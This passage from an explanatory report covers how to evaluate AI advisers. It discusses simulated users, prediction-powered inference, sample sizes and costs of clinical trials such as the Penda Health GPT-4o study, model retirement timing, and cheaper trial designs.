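Developers can test an adviser with simulators that were not used to train it. Suh and colleagues did this with a new simulator fine-tuned on more recent conversations. The assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 73.0 and the other assistant scored 82.8, which correctly predicted the one people would prefer. However, simulators can share faults, such as being too cooperative.

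Fine-tuning on real conversations helped in that study, but it isn't a general solution. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators, including one fine-tuned on users' messages, and found them less realistic than the best general-purpose models, perhaps because they were worse at following the instructions for their role. Zhou and colleagues also described the typical errors to a simulator in its prompt, which made some of its behaviour more realistic but worsened its overall match with people.

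They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people carry out a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every area. If the people's results rank the advisers differently, the simulated ranking is not a safe basis for choosing an adviser.

A small human sample can also correct the simulated result. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain how to do this with prediction-powered inference. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of couples would refinance after reading an adviser's answer. A model predicts the decisions of 10,000 couples from their circumstances, and 200 similar couples read the answer and decide for themselves. The model also predicts the decisions of those 200. The estimate is

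average prediction for the 10,000 + average of (actual decision − predicted decision) for the 200.

If the model predicts that 80% of the 10,000 would refinance, and predicts 79% for the 200 when only 61% do, it overestimates by 18 percentage points on the 200, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 80 − 18 = 62%. The correction removes the model's bias on average, however large the bias is, as long as both groups come from the same population and the model had no access to the 200 decisions when it made its predictions.

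Adding the model's predictions can make the estimate more precise than using the 200 couples alone, depending on how well the model predicts which couples refinance. If its predictions explain a share R² of the variation between couples, n real couples give about as much precision as n/(1 − R²) would without the model. The 200 couples are then equivalent to about 222 with an R² of 0.1, and about 333 with an R² of 0.4. If the model makes the same prediction for every couple, the prediction cancels out of the formula, leaving only the real couples' average. A simulator in which 0% or 100% of people choose an option in a scenario would therefore add nothing there. Poor predictions can even make the estimate less precise, if their errors vary more between couples than the decisions do.

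The gains have been modest. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. Statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by about 7 to 12%, and language models increased it by less. The value of a language model's predictions also varies with the subject. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates that they are worth about 20 human observations for predicting hourly wages and about 600 for predicting who owns a home, though neither study involved advice.

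*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) applies the same idea to A/B tests, using simulated users to reduce the number of real ones needed. To help compare two advisers, a simulator has to predict how individual people respond to each adviser's answers. The correction for one adviser's answers may be wrong for another's, especially if developers trained the second adviser on the simulator. Each new version therefore needs its own sample of real decisions. The same formula also works for payoffs, but the evaluator would have to wait six years to learn how the 200 couples had done.

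## What decision-based evaluation costs

Measuring people's real decisions costs more than evaluating the text of the advice. Measuring the outcomes of those decisions costs even more, partly because advice affects outcomes less than it affects decisions, and smaller effects take larger samples to detect.

### Why effects shrink

Suppose a program gives advice on every patient but changes the clinician's decision for only a fraction p of them, and each changed decision lowers that patient's chance of treatment failure by d. The failure rate across all patients then falls by p × d. If the program changes 20% of decisions and each change lowers the chance of failure by 2.5 percentage points, the overall rate falls by 0.5 points. If it changes only 8% of decisions, the rate falls by 0.2 points.

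To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from r₀ to r₁ with the usual 5% two-sided test, a trial needs about

7.85 × [r₀(1 − r₀) + r₁(1 − r₁)] / (r₀ − r₁)²

patients in each group. Because r₀ − r₁ equals pd, the sample grows with 1/(pd)², so a program that changes half as many decisions takes about four times as many patients to test. Starting from a failure rate of 2.0%, detecting a fall to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients per group, and detecting a fall to 1.8% takes about 73,000.

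An evaluator who measures decisions instead of outcomes needs far fewer patients, because the effect on decisions is larger: a better decision only sometimes changes the outcome. If the program raises the share of correct decisions from 50% to 58%, about 600 patients per group are enough to detect the difference. But the evaluator has to know which decisions are correct.

The formula treats patients' results as independent. To correct for patients who share a clinician, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between the results of two patients with the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial at Penda Health with a design effect of 1.5 and about 90 patients per clinical officer, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. The table applies their assumptions to a failure rate of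 2.0% without the program.

| Failure rate with the program | Patients per group, if independent | Total patients after the correction | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 | 77 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,400 | 360 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 | 219,000 | 2,400 |

The trial aimed to detect a fall to 1.0%, and its target of 9,000 patients allowed for losing 10% of them. Its best estimate was a fall of about half a point, which would take about 32,000 patients to confirm. Running the same trial for longer would not have been enough, because with a ρ of 0.006, even an unlimited number of patients from one officer provides only as much information as about 180 independent patients. A hundred officers can therefore provide the equivalent of at most 18,000 independent patients, fewer than the 21,600 the trial would have needed.

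Agweyu and colleagues write that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. That is plausible, since the formula gives about 110,000 patients for a fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, even before the correction for officers. After the trial's safety board first met, PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, hired two independent academics to work out how many patients it would take to measure such events as well. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that the number was about 139,000. Enrolling that many patients at the trial's rate would have taken more than three years. The researchers and their partners decided against extending the trial because of the work and resources involved.

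### Money and time

Grading text with a language model is cheap. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) used language models to grade summaries of patients' records. Clinicians took about ten minutes to grade each summary. The best model's grades agreed closely with theirs (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but neither set of grades measured whether the summaries improved anyone's decisions. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted medical test questions and their rubrics to Japan's health system. They paid physicians about 11,000 yen per case for roughly an hour's work, while 30,780 automated judgments cost $28.70, or about a tenth of a cent each.

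Full costs for trials are harder to find. *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens* searched for earlier studies and found none that broke down all the costs of one trial in detail. Grants give a rough idea of what it costs to evaluate AI advice. Evidence for AI in Health's *Request for Proposals* (2026) states what three large foundations will pay to evaluate tools for health workers in poorer countries. A larger grant, listed in *Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne* (Gates Foundation, 2024), funds an evaluation of language models' advice to clinicians in five African countries.

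| Method | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score (Croxford and colleagues) | 5 cents per text | 22 seconds per text |
| Expert review (Croxford and colleagues) | A clinician's time | 10 minutes per text |
| Experiment with the public (Bean and colleagues) | £2.25 for each of 1,298 participants, plus researchers' time | About three months |
| Experiment with physicians (Goh and colleagues, diagnosis) | An hour from each of 50 physicians, plus researchers' time | One month |
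| Study of a tool in early use (Evidence for AI in Health) | Up to $1 million | 3 to 12 months |
| Study of a tool's impact (Evidence for AI in Health) | Up to $3 million | 12 to 24 months |
| Evaluation in five countries (Gates Foundation) | $6.1 million | 35 months |

A small clinical study can cost much less than these limits. *eHealth Africa* (Gates Foundation, 2024) records a $220,123 grant for nine months' work on the feasibility and impact of a language model in Nigerian clinics. Drug trials can cost far more. *Tolerating bad health research* puts publicly funded British trials at about £2,987 per participant, or £97 million for 32,400 patients. A trial like Penda's should cost much less per patient because the program runs inside the clinic's existing record system and staff follow up with patients by phone.

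The AI advice accounts for almost none of the expense. The model cost about four cents per patient, or less than $200 for everyone in the program's group. The researchers also had to screen 17,626 people, obtain consent, make about 19,000 follow-up calls, and pay physicians to judge reported failures and rate records. A cheaper model would therefore save almost nothing, but halving the number of patients could save a great deal.

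Evaluation can also cost far more than the tool. At four cents a visit, running the model for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would cost $16,000, so a $3 million trial would cost as much as nearly 190 years of use. Penda would have little reason to pay for such a trial alone, but it could be worthwhile if many other health systems used the results, or if there were a serious chance that the program did harm.

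### Results about a retired model

The trial tested GPT-4o and enrolled its last patient on 16 July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, according to endoflife.date, a website that tracks software versions. In January, *Retiring GPT-4o* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The journal published the trial's results on 26 June 2026, according to epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026). OpenAI will stop offering GPT-4o to other companies' software on 14 January 2027, less than seven months after the results were published.

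Faster enrolment would not have helped much, because enrolment took only 12 weeks, while more than 11 months passed between the last patient's visit and publication. Researchers could shorten that gap by releasing results before peer review. Longer trials can also outlast the model they test. OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, and the five-country grant runs for more than twice that long.

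Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. Their results can still help people plan trials in similar clinics, because they show roughly how often treatment fails and that phone calls can reach nearly everyone. The trial lost only about 1% of patients to follow-up, though the researchers had planned for 10%. But a new model's effect on patients needs its own test, since the model may change both the quality of the advice and how willing clinicians are to follow it.

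### Designs that need fewer people

In a paired comparison, the evaluator scores two decisions about the same case, so differences between patients cancel out. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, a paired study needs only a tenth as many patients as an ordinary trial. Abaluck and colleagues used this design in Kano, comparing each health worker's plan before and after the model's comments. But a patient can receive only one treatment, so the study can't compare outcomes. The revised plan also came second, so a health worker might have improved it just by thinking about the case again.

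Evaluators can compare the outcomes of two advisers with a much smaller sample if they include only cases where the advisers would lead to different actions. Suppose the advisers disagree for 8% of patients, whose failure rate is 5% with one adviser and 2.5% with the other. The overall failure rates are 2.0% and 1.8%, so evaluators would need to follow 146,000 people in a trial of all patients. If they instead ran both advisers in the background and randomised only the patients for whom the advisers disagreed, they would need to follow about 1,800. They would have to screen about 22,500 patients to find them, but screening takes little work when a computer does it.

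If clinicians followed their assigned adviser's recommendations only half the time, the trial would need about four times as many patients as it would if they always followed them. The design also requires the evaluator to translate each piece of advice into an action beforehand, and it misses any effect of wording or explanation when both advisers recommend the same thing. Randomising by patient also lets clinicians apply what they learn from one adviser to patients assigned to the other.

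Choosing an outcome that occurs more often can also make a study less expensive. At Penda, treatment failure, a composite of several kinds of bad result, occurred 196 times, compared with 31 deaths and hospital admissions. But a composite counts a return visit for a cough the same as a death, so fewer return visits could hide an increase in deaths.

A continuous measure, such as blood pressure or a symptom score, can do even better because every patient contributes information. If health follows a bell curve and "failure" means ending up in the worst 2%, a trial that records only who failed needs about eight times as many patients to detect a small overall shift as one that records everyone's position on the curve. But a small improvement in the average may consist of benefits that nobody notices, and it doesn't show whether the sickest patients did better. epocrates suggests that future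 trials may need composite or process measures. Process measures would be cheaper, but they may improve when little else does, as in Kano and Nairobi.

Adaptive allocation assigns more of a trial's later patients to whichever adviser is doing better, or drops an adviser that is clearly worse. It is most useful when there are many advisers to compare. With only two, an uneven split makes the comparison less precise, and a trial that assigns 80% of patients to one adviser needs 56% more patients to match the precision of an even split. Results must also arrive quickly enough to guide later assignments, so the method can work for an outcome measured after two weeks but not for a mortgage that takes six years to assess. If patients are sicker in the rainy season and the trial assigns more patients to one adviser during those months, the comparison will be unfair unless the analysis accounts for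 the date.

A standing trial could keep up as new models replace old ones. The clinics, approvals and follow-up staff stay in place, and each new model version gets its own group of patients. Versions tested at the same time can share a control group, so testing four takes five groups instead of the eight that four separate trials would need. But the clinics have to keep treating some patients without the tool for as long as the trial runs, which becomes hard to justify if early versions prove beneficial.

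A trial also has limited time to test each version of a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a widely available model. At Penda's rate of enrolment, a trial could recruit about 21,000 patients in six months, which is too few to detect a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5% after the correction for officers. Pooling results from several versions would increase the sample, but it assumes the versions work about equally well and could hide a worse one.

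Simulated users and logged decisions can reduce costs further, with the biases and imprecision described in earlier sections.

### Whether the result would repeat

A large sample gives a precise average, but the average may not apply to a particular clinic or clinician. Agweyu and colleagues estimated how much the program's effect varied between Penda's 16 clinics. Taken at face value, their estimate implies that the effect at nearly all similar clinics would be somewhere between halving the odds of treatment failure and raising them by 17%. The data are also compatible with almost no variation between clinics, or with effects ranging from cutting the odds by 80% to nearly tripling them.

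All 16 clinics belong to Penda, a private, urban network that regularly audits its staff and gives them feedback. The program might help more in clinics with lower standards, or help less if officers there have no colleagues to coach them in using it. A trial with fewer patients at each of many different clinics might settle this, but adding more patients at Penda wouldn't.

Finding out who benefits takes even larger samples. Suppose half the clinicians in a trial are experienced and half are not. Detecting a difference between the program's effects on the two groups takes four times as many patients as detecting an average effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the difference is half as large. Such differences can matter more than the average effect. For example, an AI adviser for Kenyan business owners seems to have harmed the weaker businesses.

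Researchers may be unable to repeat the Penda trial exactly after January 2027, unless OpenAI agrees to keep GPT-4o running for them. Which version the trial used is also unclear. The trial's paper describes it as the May 2025 release, but enrolment began in April 2025 and endoflife.date lists GPT-4o's release as May 2024, so the year may be an error.

Trials that measure many outcomes will also find some differences by chance. Agweyu and colleagues made nine comparisons of how officers handled particular conditions and drugs, without adjusting for the number of tests. One difference was statistically significant (p = 0.023), with officers who had the program classifying fewer patients as being at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). The researchers suggest that the program may have identified some of these patients as already having the disease. But if the program affected none of the nine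 outcomes and they were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low. The lower spending on antibiotics needs similar caution, because the researchers compared several categories of medicine and chose to do so only after the trial. If it is real, the saving of about 15 cents per patient would more than pay for the model.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. With nine outcomes, each needs a p-value below about 0.006, and keeping the same chance of detecting an effect requires about two thirds more patients. The improvements in ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans easily meet this stricter threshold. Researchers can avoid needing the extra patients by naming one main outcome in advance, as Agweyu and colleagues did with treatment failure, but they then have to treat the other results as ideas to test in a later trial.
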